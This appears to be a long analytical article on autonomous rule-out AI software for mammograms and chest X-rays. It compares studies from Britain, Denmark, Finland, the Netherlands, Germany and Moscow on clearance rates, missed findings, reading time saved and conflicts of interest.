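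Rule-out software can give only one answer, "normal", so its coverage is the clearance rate and its selective risk is the miss rate among cleared exams. In the Dutch data, the risk was 4.8% at 19% coverage and 14.5% at 45% coverage. Mastrianni and colleagues also analyse systems that clear the exams with the lowest scores and automatically recall the patients with the highest.

Some selective methods come with a statistical guarantee. The developer trains the model, then uses a separate sample to find a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate on answered cases below a chosen limit. Other methods train the model to predict and to decline cases at the same time. Either way, a guarantee from past data covers new patients only if their exams resemble those in the sample. A new scanner or a change in who gets referred can break that condition without visible sign.

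The model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has missed a finding. Modern neural networks are often overconfident, as Shafie and colleagues note, and a score that looks like a probability may not be one. They trained their network on batches in which a quarter of the images showed cancer, far more than in the screening population. This helps the network learn from rare cases, but it also means that a score of 0.05 doesn't represent a 5% chance of cancer. The researchers treat the scores only as a way to rank exams.

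Images unlike anything in the training data are a harder problem, because the network still gives them a score. A low score means that the image lacks the patterns that went with disease in training, and a rare tumour may lack them too. This may be why Lunit's software missed the mass at the root of the lung in the Dutch study.

A network can also learn patterns that have nothing to do with disease. If most of the cancers in its training data came from one hospital, it may give higher scores to images with that hospital's contrast or noise. Exams showing cancer from other hospitals would then score too low and could go unread by a radiologist.

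Resetting the threshold with local exams corrects part of this. When Shafie and colleagues took software trained on the American and Australian exams to Newfoundland, they left the network unchanged but chose a new threshold using Newfoundland exams. Their version met the 98% target and cleared 13%, while the version with ordinary training missed the target again. A new threshold helps when all the scores at a hospital have moved up or down together, but not when a single strange image scores lower than hundreds of healthy ones. Catching that image would require a separate check for unfamiliar images before the software clears any exam.

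### Weighing a missed cancer against false alarms

Clearing an exam can also help a patient. Radiologists recall some healthy women for more imaging or a biopsy, and a woman whose mammogram the software clears avoids that false alarm. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two universities proposed a way to weigh these avoided alarms against the cancers lost. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Equivalent Relative Utility (ERU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, start by assigning a value, or utility, to each of the four possible outcomes of a reading. The relative utility compares what is at stake for a woman with cancer and for a woman without:

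relative utility = (value of finding a cancer − value of missing it) ÷ (value of correctly clearing a healthy woman − value of recalling her)

A relative utility of 100 means that finding one more cancer is worth up to 100 more false alarms. The researchers estimate this number from how radiologists behave. Any radiologist could find a few more cancers by recalling more women. If experienced radiologists stop at the right point, the relative utility is the number of extra false alarms per extra cancer found at that point. An earlier analysis of a large American mammography study estimated it at 162.

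The equivalent relative utility (ERU) is the exchange rate that a particular rule-out system offers:

ERU = false alarms avoided ÷ detected cancers lost

If it is above 162, the system gives up cancers at a better price than radiologists already accept.

Fan and colleagues applied this to an American study of 26,540 mammograms, 191 of them with cancer. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 93.5%. The study simulated an AI that cleared 19.3% of the exams, which lowered sensitivity to 90.1% and raised specificity to 94.2%.

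- **Detected cancers lost:** 0.5% of 191, or about 1.
- **False alarms avoided:** 0.7% of the 26,349 exams without cancer, or about 184.

That is roughly 184 false alarms avoided for one cancer; Fan and colleagues calculate 189. Both figures are above 162, so the system seems slightly better than radiologists alone. But the result depends on a single cancer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 56 to infinity, and the researchers estimate a 72% chance that the true value exceeds 162.

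The trade got worse as more exams were cleared. The ERU was 114.5 with 20% of exams cleared, 70.8 with 30% and 44.2 with 50%. The ERU is unstable with so few cancers, as shown by its drop from 189 to 114.5 when clearance rose by less than one percentage point. The decline at higher clearance rates is more convincing, because at 50% the upper confidence limit of 83 is still well below 162.

The ERU counts a finding as lost only if the radiologist would have caught it, whereas the miss rate among cleared exams counts every finding in the exams the software clears. The 44-year-old Danish man with pneumonia, whose X-ray both ChestLink and the radiologist called normal, would add to the miss rate but not to the losses in the ERU. The comparison with the radiologist is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to change its practice, although the patient's pneumonia was missed either way.

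Software does less harm when the cancers it misses are ones the radiologist would also have missed. Mastrianni and colleagues prove a version of this mathematically and check it on real mammograms. On the Stockholm exams, the AI's scores for women with cancer agreed fairly closely with the radiologist's decisions. In a simulation, an AI that cleared half of the healthy women reduced the radiologist's sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points at any level of breast density. On an American dataset, a weaker AI, also set to clear half of the images without cancer, reduced sensitivity from 76.3% to 69.7%.

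These simulations take past readings and relabel every exam below the threshold as normal. Relabeling can't create a new recall, so sensitivity can't rise and specificity can't fall. Better specificity in such a simulation therefore shows very little. In a real clinic, radiologists might become more willing to recall women once they know that the clearest normal exams have been removed. Fan and colleagues argue that a simulation therefore gives a lower bound on the benefit, though this assumes that radiologists adjust sensibly.

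The weakest part of the framework is the 162. It comes from American radiologists reading alone and has a large uncertainty. Using it as a baseline also assumes that their current practice strikes the right balance between missed cancers and false alarms, and women invited to screening might choose a different one. The figure doesn't apply to Europe either, where double reading leads to far fewer recalls, so there are fewer false alarms to avoid. For a Norwegian programme, Fan and colleagues calculated an ERU of about 39 with 50% of exams cleared and 24 with 70% cleared. These figures can show that clearing 70% is a worse trade than clearing 50%, but without a European baseline they can't show whether clearing 50% is acceptable.

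The formula also leaves out radiologists' time, and saving that time is the main reason for using rule-out. A programme with too few readers might reasonably accept an ERU below the baseline if the alternative were long delays, but it would need to know how much time rule-out would save.

### Exams removed and time saved

Clearing 20% of exams does not save 20% of the reading time, because a clearly normal exam is quicker to read than one with something to measure, compare and describe. If c is the clearance rate, and radiologists would spend an average of t₁ seconds on each cleared exam and t₂ seconds on each referred exam, then:

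share of reading time saved = c × t₁ ÷ (c × t₁ + (1 − c) × t₂)

The share of time equals the share of exams only when the two kinds take equally long.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the publication of Germany's PRAIM study, reports that radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. The AI tagged 56.7% as normal. For every 1,000 exams, the normal group would take about 6.1 hours to read and the others 8.1, so leaving the normal group unread would remove 57% of the exams but 43% of the reading time.

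These radiologists could see the "normal" tag, which may have made them faster. The study couldn't measure how long reading takes without AI. The 43% is therefore the additional saving for a programme that already uses such software to assist its readers. A programme whose radiologists now read without AI might save more.

For chest X-rays the gap is smaller. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists over four months and 18,680 X-rays, with the AI's results hidden for half of that time. While the results were hidden, the radiologists took a mean of 13.1 seconds when the AI had detected nothing and 18.4 seconds when it had detected an abnormality. The average over all X-rays was 14.8 seconds. Removing 20% of all exams, taken only from those with no detected abnormality, would therefore save just under 18% of the reading time. The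 true saving is probably lower, because reading time rose with the abnormality score and rule-out software clears the exams with the lowest scores.

The time saved is also small in absolute terms. A hospital that takes 500 chest X-rays a day and clears 100 of them would save about 22 minutes of reading. The saving is even smaller where radiologists can already see the AI's results, because in the period of the study when they could, they needed only 10.8 seconds for an X-ray on which the AI had detected nothing. Schalekamp and colleagues are similarly reserved about their own 15%, though they expect the time to add up across the very large number of chest X-rays.

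## Chest X-rays in hospitals and general practice: how many are cleared and what is missed

In the year-long silent trial by Storey and colleagues, the commercial program Annalise CXR Enterprise analysed 63,083 adult chest X-rays from five British hospital sites. It cleared 12,422 (19.7%) as normal. Experts confirmed 31 clinically significant misses among the cleared X-rays.

The published miss rate is 0.05%, which is 31 missed cases divided by all 63,083 exams. That total includes 50,661 exams that the program called abnormal, which a radiologist would still read. Among the cleared exams, the miss rate is 0.25%, or about 1 in 400. With only 31 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 in 590 and 1 in 280. At 1 in 400, a hospital that takes 500 chest X-rays a day and clears a fifth of them would miss a clinically significant finding about every four days.

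All 31 findings are losses compared with current practice, because a radiologist had reported each one. The experts reviewed exams where the program and the radiologist's report disagreed, so the count excludes findings that both missed.

Most of the 31 were subtle or overlapped with something else on the image. A chest X-ray flattens the chest into one picture, so a small tumour behind the heart or a collarbone may show only as a slight change in the shade of grey.

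### How computer labelling affects the count

The British researchers used natural language processing (NLP), software that extracts information from written text, to label the radiologists' reports as normal or abnormal, because reading tens of thousands of reports by hand would take months. Such software makes mistakes. For example, it may label a report as abnormal because it contains the word "pneumonia", even if the full sentence is "the pneumonia seen in March has cleared".

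About 11,670 exams (18.5%) were normal according to both the AI and the report. The AI called roughly 750 more exams normal that the NLP software labelled abnormal. The researchers excluded 412 labelling errors. If all 412 were in this group, as seems likely, more than half of the apparent misses were labelling errors and about 340 were real disagreements, including the 31 significant ones.

The miss rate among cleared exams is 6% with the raw labels, 2.7% with corrected labels, and 0.25% when only clinically significant findings count. The trial's published sensitivity of 97% seems to use the raw labels. Correcting them would raise it to nearly 99%.

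The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the NLP software labels an abnormal report as normal and the AI also misses the abnormality, the two agree and no expert reviews the case. Keski-Filppula and colleagues checked for this in their Finnish study by reading all 1,499 reports where the AI and the label agreed on "normal". They found eight mislabelled reports, and two radiologists judged all eight X-rays normal or insignificant. At the same rate, the British trial would have about 60 such cases, probably few of them serious.

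### ChestLink from Finland to Birmingham

The Finnish researchers knew of only one earlier study like theirs, by Dyer and colleagues in 2021. That study tested behold.ai's software, which classed 584 X-rays as normal with high confidence. Four of them (1 in 146) showed a critical finding: two lung masses, a nodule and an area of consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung.

ChestLink did better in Finnish primary care. It cleared 1,701 of 9,579 exams (17.8%). After the re-reading described earlier, nine of these counted as misses, or about 1 in 190. Four patients had a slightly enlarged heart, four had slightly increased shadowing in the lungs that might have been mild pneumonia, and one had a little fluid around a lung. The researchers found no missed masses or collapsed lungs and considered the danger to patients negligible.

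That judgement is plausible for the nine, but the researchers had no CT scans or follow-up to confirm it. The two radiologists who re-read the disputed exams had also co-written the study. Oxipit supplied both ChestLink and the NLP software that labelled the reports, and one of the five authors worked for the company. Oxipit's announcement of the results (2022) named only the four authors from Oulu. It described the study as a "real-world clinical test", though the study used stored X-rays from 2019 and 2020.

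Plesner and colleagues used a stronger reference standard in their 2023 study of Danish hospital patients. Two chest radiologists labelled every X-ray without seeing the AI's results, and a third settled disagreements. This can reveal findings that both the AI and the original report missed. The software was ChestLink version 2.6, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

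| Danish reference standard | Cleared | Referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Abnormal but not critical | 9 | 474 | 483 |
| Critical | 1 | 616 | 617 |
| Total | 130 | 1,399 | 1,529 |

ChestLink referred 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal exams, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The other 10 were among the 130 exams it cleared, so 1 in 13 cleared exams was abnormal.

Among outpatients, who tend to be healthier, ChestLink correctly cleared 11.6% of the X-rays, compared with 7.8% overall, according to RSNA. Louis Plesner said that he and his colleagues could not find an X-ray on which the algorithm had made "a major mistake". The 44-year-old man's pneumonia, the one critical miss, was very faint on the X-ray, which may be why Plesner did not count it as major.

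The Danish study was too small to measure rare misses. A later retrospective audit at University Hospital Birmingham included far more exams (Kale, Vadera and colleagues, *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs*). The results presented at a radiology conference in December 2024 covered 82,761 reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. ChestLink cleared 9,821 exams, about 12%. It classified 426 X-rays as normal when the clinician had reported an abnormality, and 15 of these, about 1 in 650 cleared exams, were clinically significant.

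Aditya Kale, the radiologist who led the audit, later gave figures for a larger dataset in a company interview, Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale*. The hospital had nearly 200,000 chest X-rays from one year. About 140,000 were of a type that ChestLink could process, and it cleared just under 15,000 of them. Kale put the reduction in workload at 10.5%, counting only the X-rays ChestLink could process. The reduction is about 7.5% if all the chest X-rays from that year are counted.

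Kale also said that the disagreement rate fell from 4% to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed the cases. The conference results included a similar initial figure, 4.3%, which was a share of cleared exams. If the 1% is also a share of cleared exams, about 150 of them had a confirmed abnormality of some kind. But Kale described it as a share of the cases that should count as abnormal, which would mean about 770 cleared exams had one. The team needs to clarify what the 1% measures before anyone relies on the larger dataset.

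Kale thought going straight to full use "might be a step too far" and wanted a silent trial first. He was still modelling what would have happened to patients whose diagnoses ChestLink missed. Old X-rays are useful for this because the hospital already knows what happened to the patients afterwards.

The company reports a sensitivity of 99.9% on about 20,000 exams from Leiden (Oxipit), but this figure is harder to use without the number of abnormal exams. If half were abnormal, the AI would have missed about 10 among the 3,000 to 4,000 exams it cleared, or roughly 3 per 1,000, which would be close to the rate in the other large samples.

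### Is the software more sensitive than radiologists?

The 2023 Danish study also scored the reports radiologists had written in ordinary practice. They mentioned an abnormality in 779 of 1,078 abnormal exams, a sensitivity of 72.3%, compared with 99.1% for the software. For critical findings, the figures were 558 of 597 (93.5%) for the reports and 616 of 617 (99.8%) for the software.

These figures make the software look much better than it is, because it referred 91.5% of all the exams. Referring 91.5% of exams at random would also catch about 91.5% of the abnormal ones, well above the radiologists' 72.3%, and would come close to the radiologists' sensitivity for critical findings. ChestLink was clearly better than chance, but its sensitivity can't be compared with a radiologist's unless both classify a similar share of exams as abnormal.

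The 72.3% is also unfair to the radiologists because the reference standard counted every abnormality, including slight wear in the spine and an extra rib. A radiologist who sees such a finding may leave it out of the report because it has nothing to do with the patient's cough. The reports don't show whether a radiologist overlooked a finding or thought it not worth mentioning.

Critical findings are a better comparison because a radiologist would rarely leave one out on purpose. A radiologist might do so if the patient's doctors already knew about it, as with fluid on the lung that has not changed since the day before. The researchers excluded 22 reports as insufficient, and the totals imply that 20 of those patients had a critical finding. The radiologists' sensitivity would rise to 93.7% if they had caught all 20 and fall to 90.4% if they had missed them all. So the exclusions make little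 difference, and the reports did omit about 1 critical finding in 15.

The reports omitted 39 critical findings, and rule-out would have left that number unchanged if radiologists had read the referred exams as they did before. Of the 39, 38 were on exams that ChestLink referred as suspicious to a radiologist, who could still miss the finding. ChestLink also missed the other one, the 44-year-old man's pneumonia.

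This result is favourable for ChestLink, which would have removed 130 exams from the radiologists' work without missing any critical finding they had caught. But 130 exams are too few to be confident of that, and the result doesn't show that patients would get more sensitive reading. To make reading more sensitive, the software would have to help with the exams it refers to radiologists, for example by marking the suspicious spot.

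Nash and colleagues propose that autonomous software should at least meet the standards Britain's Royal College of Radiologists sets for people who report chest X-rays. Rule-out software should be tested only on the exams it clears. A study would need new readers to examine many of these exams, and would then compare the serious findings the software missed with those the original radiologists missed on the same images.

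### Are the software's misses more serious?

Even if the software and radiologists missed equally many findings, the software's misses could do more harm than the radiologists'. The Danish group's 2024 study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, tested this on 1,961 patients. Its patients probably overlap with those in the 2023 study, because both studies used the same number of hospitals and the same month.

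The software was a commercial product that its maker had not designed for this purpose. The vendor rescaled the software's scores for 85 findings and used the highest to measure how likely an X-ray was to be "remarkable", meaning it showed more than trivial findings. Of the 1,231 remarkable exams, the radiologists' reports had treated 158 as unremarkable. The researchers chose a threshold at which the software also missed 158, so both had a sensitivity of 87.2%.

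A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing who had made it. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a miss was critical if the radiologist would phone the referring doctor at once, check whether the doctor already knew, or write that the patient needed follow-up imaging. It was clinically significant if the finding should lead to some action, and insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but needed none.

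| Grade of miss | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The software missed almost twice as many critical findings, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01). The other two differences could easily be due to chance. Plesner attributes the gap to radiologists having clinical context that the software lacks.

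Part of the gap may arise because radiologists saw some of the findings counted among their 100 insignificant misses and chose not to mention them. In that case, they overlooked fewer than 158, and matching the software to 158 allowed it too many misses. A fairer comparison would probably show a smaller difference, but the data can't show how much smaller.

Nobody would run rule-out at a sensitivity of 87.2%. At 95.4%, the software missed no more critical findings than the radiologists' reports did. It missed about 57 findings in total, and roughly one in four of these was critical, compared with one in 11 of the radiologists' misses. A hospital therefore can't assume that software is as safe as its radiologists because it has the same sensitivity, and has to set the software to miss far fewer findings than they do.

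### What a stricter threshold costs

The researchers also reported results at three stricter thresholds. At a sensitivity of 99.9%, the software cleared 180 exams and missed one remarkable finding. At 99.0% it cleared 356 and missed 12, and at 98.0% it cleared 409 and missed 24.

| Sensitivity | Clearance rate | Misses per 1,000 cleared exams |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9.2% | 6 |
| 99.0% | 18.2% | 34 |
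| 98.0% | 20.9% | 59 |

Lowering the AI's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% is a better trade-off than lowering it from 99.0% to 98.0%. The first step doubles the number of exams cleared, and about one in 16 of the additional exams has a remarkable finding that is missed. The second step clears only 53 more exams, and 12 of them, nearly one in four, have a remarkable finding.

RSNA's press release quotes Plesner as saying that the method could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. Reaching 20% requires the loosest of the three thresholds. The error comparison also has the software and the radiologists reading the same exams separately, whereas in rule-out the radiologists would still read every exam the software did not clear. The radiologists missed 158 remarkable exams, and they would still miss any of these that the software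 passed to them. The software would add a miss whenever it cleared an exam with a finding that the radiologists had caught.

One such patient was a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that looked like pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist reported it and sent her for a CT scan. The software would have cleared her X-ray at the 98.0% threshold but would have referred her at 99.0%.

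In the opposite case, the radiologist's report missed enlarged lymph nodes at the root of a 30-year-old woman's lung, but the software referred her X-ray at every threshold. She would have benefited only if the referral made a radiologist look again or more closely. In a third patient, a 49-year-old woman, both the report and the software, even at its strictest threshold, missed a fresh rib fracture.

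Schalekamp and colleagues reported 13 urgent findings per 1,000 cleared exams at the conservative threshold and 37 at the default threshold. Four urgent findings were missed at the conservative threshold. All three reference radiologists agreed that one of these, a mass at the root of the lung, was urgent, and CT confirmed it. Only two of the three radiologists considered each of the others urgent: a harmless lymph node, possible minor scarring from old tuberculosis, and a small shadow beside the heart that the original report had described but no CT scan had confirmed.

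The conservative threshold may have cleared only one patient with a serious, confirmed disease out of 314, but that patient had a possible cancer. The researchers assumed that radiologists would miss urgent findings at a similar rate but did not test this on their own X-rays.

### X-rays requested by general practitioners

Two English hospital trusts, one in Somerset and the other in Calderdale and Huddersfield, came closest to using rule-out live for general practice. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of behold.ai's red dot software on 4,654 X-rays over six weeks in 2023. The software took a mean of seven seconds to return a result and issued a normal report for the exams with the lowest scores.

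A radiologist then read every exam the software had cleared, almost always within 24 hours. British rules did not allow autonomous rule-out, so the software was not used that way, although the paper calls the reporting autonomous. The audit gives unusually direct evidence about cleared exams because a human looked at all of them, including those where the original reading would have agreed with the software.

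The auditor judged 36 of the 930 cleared exams abnormal, or about 1 in 26. The paper's error rate of 0.77% is 36 divided by all 4,654 exams, cleared or not. None of the 36 was clinically significant. Ten showed old or harmless bone changes, such as healed rib fractures.

Nine of the 36 were poor images, and seven of those cut off the top or the bottom corners of the lungs. The Finnish researchers had removed images like these before their test. The software still gave these nine images low scores, so a hospital can't rely on the score to detect an incomplete X-ray. It would need a separate check of image quality, or a radiographer to retake the X-ray before sending it.

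Finding no significant misses in 930 X-rays is encouraging but not very informative. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 310, which is above the 1 in 400 found in the silent trial. The paper's list of significant findings includes masses, nodules and collapsed lungs but not consolidation, so a pneumonia like the 44-year-old Danish man's might not have counted.

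One radiologist audited 84% of the cleared exams, with no second reader. All five authors worked for behold.ai or held shares or options in it. They also adjusted the thresholds afterwards so that the software cleared exactly 20% of exams at each site. In live use, it had cleared different proportions at the two trusts, so at least one trust had not used the setting behind these results.

Doctors at the two trusts said they would not have called many of the 36 exams abnormal. With a definition closer to theirs, the number fell to 22, and Smith and colleagues proposed using that definition in future. This would reduce pointless alerts, and it would also lower the reported error rate without any change in the software.

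In a smaller British study, the AI did miss a cancer. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device in recognizing normal chest radiographs* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, on 522 X-rays requested by general practitioners and outpatient clinics. It called 348 of them (67%) normal, and two of these were misses. One patient had an unusually full lung root, but a later CT scan was normal. The other had faint shadowing in the upper left chest that turned out to be cancer.

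The high clearance rate has two main causes. The researchers counted an X-ray as normal if the patient needed no further imaging or follow-up, and by that standard 88% were normal, compared with 48% in the Finnish study. They also used the manufacturer's default threshold. A lower threshold would have caught both missed exams and still cleared about 238 exams, or 46%. But the researchers identified it after they knew which exams the software had missed, so it might not prevent misses in new exams.

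A newer version of qXR detected the cancer on the same X-ray, but a hospital that updates its software is no longer using the version the study tested. Five of the paper's seven authors worked for Qure.ai.

Software that works well as an assistant can be poor at ruling out abnormalities. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, the Oxipit product that supplies ChestLink's findings, on 1,470 patients, nearly all from outpatient care. ChestEye labelled 1,089 exams as free of heart and lung findings, but 93 of them (about 1 in 12) had one. It missed nodules in 29 of the 65 patients who had them. A hospital that treated ChestEye's negative results as final reports would be running a much riskier system than ChestLink.

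### The results side by side

The table divides the counts from each study by the number of exams the software cleared. It uses each research group's own definition of "serious".

| Study and software | Patients | Reference standard | Clearance rate | Any abnormality, per 1,000 cleared | Serious finding, per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey and colleagues, Annalise | Five British hospital sites | Reports; experts reviewed disagreements | 19.7% | About 27 | 2.5 (clinically significant) |
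| Keski-Filppula and colleagues, ChestLink | Finnish primary care | Reports; two radiologists re-read disagreements | 17.8% | 92 before re-reading | 5.3 (potentially significant) |
| Plesner and colleagues 2023, ChestLink | Four Danish hospitals | Chest radiologists read every exam | 8.5% | 77 | 7.7 (critical) |
| Birmingham audit (AuntMinnie), ChestLink | British inpatients and outpatients | Reports; team reviewed disagreements | About 12% | 43 | 1.5 (clinically significant) |
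| Schalekamp and colleagues, Lunit, conservative threshold | Two Dutch hospitals | Three chest radiologists read every exam | 18.8% | 191 | 13 (urgent) |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, Lunit, default threshold | Two Dutch hospitals | Three chest radiologists read every exam | 45.1% | 413 | 37 (urgent) |
| Smith and colleagues, red dot | British general practice | One radiologist read each cleared exam | 20.0% | 39 | 0 (clinically significant) |
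| Kumar and colleagues, qXR | British general practice and outpatients | Two radiologists read every exam | 66.7% | Not counted | 5.7 (needing follow-up) |

Ranking the products by the last column would be a mistake. "Critical" covered 40% of patients in the 2023 Danish study but 1.1% in the Dutch study, where radiologists put most serious diseases under "urgent". The Danish rate of 7.7 per 1,000 comes from a single patient. Kumar and colleagues found two misses in 348, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21 per 1,000.

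The reported rates may depend as much on the reference standard as on the software. The two lowest rates above zero, 1.5 and 2.5, come from studies in which experts reviewed only the exams where the software and the original report disagreed. The Danish researchers would have found no critical misses with that method, because the original report had also missed the pneumonia. The studies in which radiologists read every exam had higher rates, though they were also smaller and used different definitions.

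The two large British samples are the most useful for a hospital that wants to know what it would lose by switching. Together they include about 22,000 cleared exams, and in 46 of them, or roughly 1 in 480, the software missed a clinically significant finding that a clinician had reported. The total number of serious findings on cleared exams must be higher, since it also includes those that both missed. We don't yet know how much higher, because no study has had independent experts re-read thousands of cleared hospital exams.

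### Why a recent review gives different figures

The 2026 review of 11 chest X-ray AI studies by Vasilev and colleagues reports that the software sorted an average of 42.3% of exams on its own, far above the clearance rates in most of the studies here. The review includes people screened without symptoms, which legitimately raises the average, but its main table also contains errors.

The review gives 53% as the share of exams sorted in the Dutch study. As with its Danish figure, this is the share of normal exams that the software cleared. The software actually cleared 18.8% of all exams. The same row lists 867 normal exams as correctly cleared, but the study contained only 479.

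The row for the 2021 study by Dyer and colleagues gives a specificity of 98.3%, with 10 normal exams referred to a radiologist. But Keski-Filppula and colleagues report that the software in that study cleared 24.9% of the normal exams. There must then have been about 2,300 normal exams, with about 1,700 of them referred rather than 10.

The 42.3% that the reviewers call a weighted average is the plain average of the 12 percentages in the table, so a dataset of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of X-rays would give about 77%, but that would be no more useful, because three very large datasets from screening and similar settings would determine almost all of it. In one of those, from India, the software sorted 99.8% of exams but cleared 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones.

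The pooled specificity of 94.8% has the same weakness because it includes the wrong figure for the study by Dyer and colleagues. Its confidence interval runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, too wide to help a hospital estimate how many exams it could clear. The review rates the certainty of its evidence as low, yet its abstract concludes that these systems are ready for clinical practice. Its first author also led the Moscow study that the review treats as the benchmark for real-world use.

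## Mass chest X-ray programmes: Moscow's results and its analysis of errors

In April 2024 the Moscow government issued decree 869-PP, which set up an experiment in interpreting X-rays automatically. Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025), in *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, cite the decree as the basis for their work. The city takes about two million chest X-rays and fluorographies a year, most of them preventive, so the experiment could be far larger than any hospital study of rule-out.

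Three Russian products sort the exams. They come from PhthisisBioMed, Third Opinion and Medical Screening Systems, the maker of Celsus. The researchers set all three to a sensitivity of 1.0 and treated specificity as unimportant.

If the software finds nothing, its report goes into the patient's electronic record. Otherwise a radiologist at the city's reference centre reads the exam, and the patient gets the result within 24 hours. Compulsory health insurance pays for the AI at a special rate, according to India Education Diary.

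### Does anyone read the cleared exams?

Under the city's plan, specialists at the clinic of a Moscow medical academy were to check the AI's reports. *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) confirms that radiologists interpreted and reported the exams during the 2024 study, as Russian law required. The study therefore tested what rule-out would miss while radiologists were still reading the exams.

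What has happened since is less clear. The city had said that if the experiment succeeded, it would consider permanently allowing AI to report without a further check by a doctor. When Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues published the results in 2025, they called for new regulations to make autonomous use lawful, which suggests that the existing ones did not allow it. In the 2026 paper, practical adoption is still a decision to be made.

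HealthManagement, on the other hand, describes a service operating in 2026 in which normal reports go straight into the patient's record and only abnormal images go to a radiologist. That would be autonomous rule-out, unless someone checks the normal exams afterwards, as happened in 2024. No public source appears to say that those checks have stopped.

The same article lists autonomous chest X-ray sorting among the services that MosMedAI, a national platform, offers outside Moscow. The platform had connected 75 regions by spring 2026, according to mos.ru's *Sergei Sobyanin* (2026). The mayor's account describes AI as completing "the initial analysis" and doesn't mention exams that no human reads.

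### One significant miss in 1,090 cleared exams

From May to September 2024, the three products processed 575,549 exams and cleared 315,491 of them (54.8%). Experts found an abnormality in 411 of the cleared exams, and it was clinically significant in 290.

The published rate of significant misses is 0.05%, or 290 of all 575,549 exams. As in the British silent trial, that total includes the referred exams, which numbered 260,058. Among the cleared exams alone, the rate is 0.092%, or about 1 in 1,090. If all 411 abnormalities are counted, it is about 1 in 770.

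The estimate rests on 290 misses, so its 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 1 in 1,225 to 1 in 970. If the city sorted two million exams a year with the same results, the software would clear about 1.1 million of them and miss about 1,000 significant findings.

Moscow's miss rate is less than half the 1 in 480 of the two large British hospital samples, but its patients were much less likely to be ill. If 99% of fluorographies are normal, as the mayor said, clearing them at random would miss disease in only 1 in 100. The software's miss rate was about 11 times lower than that, if his figure applies to these exams.

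### Who decided which exams were normal?

Bazhin and colleagues describe the misses as disagreements between the software and expert doctors. If the experts carefully read every exam the software cleared, this is a better test than reviewing only the exams where the software conflicted with the ordinary report, but the experts could also have missed findings.

*A New Model of Organizing Mass Screening* (Vasilev, Tyrov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same centre, cites a range of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists' sensitivity on chest X-rays, which suggests how much a single read can miss. If the experts in 2024 found that share of the significant misses, the true number was between about 300 and 540, or 1 in 1,040 to 1 in 580 cleared exams.

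The 2023 study's data also contain a hint of this. Radiologists reported 670 of 88,048 fluorographies as abnormal, or 7.6 per 1,000. In a subset of 1,000 exams read by doctors who had scored above 95% in quality audits, 21 were abnormal, nearly three times the overall rate. Those doctors may have had sicker patients, but they may also have found abnormalities that other radiologists would have missed.

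The people who ran the 2024 study had a stake in it. Seven of the 11 authors worked for the Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine, which belongs to the city's health department. The centre runs clinical trials for companies that want to register medical AI, develops national standards for it, and houses the reference centre that reads the referred exams. The other four authors came from the academy whose clinic checked the AI's reports.

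One of the centre's researchers may also have a tie to a product. *PhthisisBioMed Artificial Medical Intelligence*, by Gogoberidze, Klassen and colleagues, lists as a co-author A.V. Vladzimirsky, who is apparently the centre's deputy director for research. None of this makes the counts wrong, and the centre has published its misses in more detail than most companies do. An outside group should still re-read a sample of the cleared exams.

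### Why the review counts no false alarms

The 2026 review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues gives the Moscow study a specificity of 100%, with no false positives in more than half a million exams. Its table lists 260,058 abnormal exams as correctly detected, which is exactly the number the software referred, because the reviewers counted every referred exam as abnormal.

That can't be right if 99% of the exams were normal. Only about 5,800 would have shown disease, so more than 250,000 of the referred exams would have been false alarms, and the specificity would be about 55%. The programme defined "normal" strictly, so more than 1% of exams would count as abnormal. Vasilev, Pestrenin and colleagues found in *Frequency of abnormal findings on chest radiographs* that 16.7% of chest X-rays were abnormal, though their data may include patients with symptoms. Even at that rate, about 164,000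 normal exams would have gone to a radiologist, and the specificity would have been about 66%.

The same assumption inflates the sensitivity, which the review gives as 99.9%. If 16.7% of exams were abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 99.7%. If 1% were abnormal, the sensitivity would be about 95%, so the software would have missed one in 20 abnormal exams. The centre could settle this by publishing what radiologists found in the 260,058 referred exams.

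The error carries over into the review's conclusions. To estimate how many people the software would misclassify in practice, the reviewers assume that 45% of X-rays are abnormal. But 45% is the share that the software referred in Moscow, and the review's introduction puts the true share of abnormal X-rays at 1% to 20%.

### A sensitivity of 1.0 measured on 21 exams

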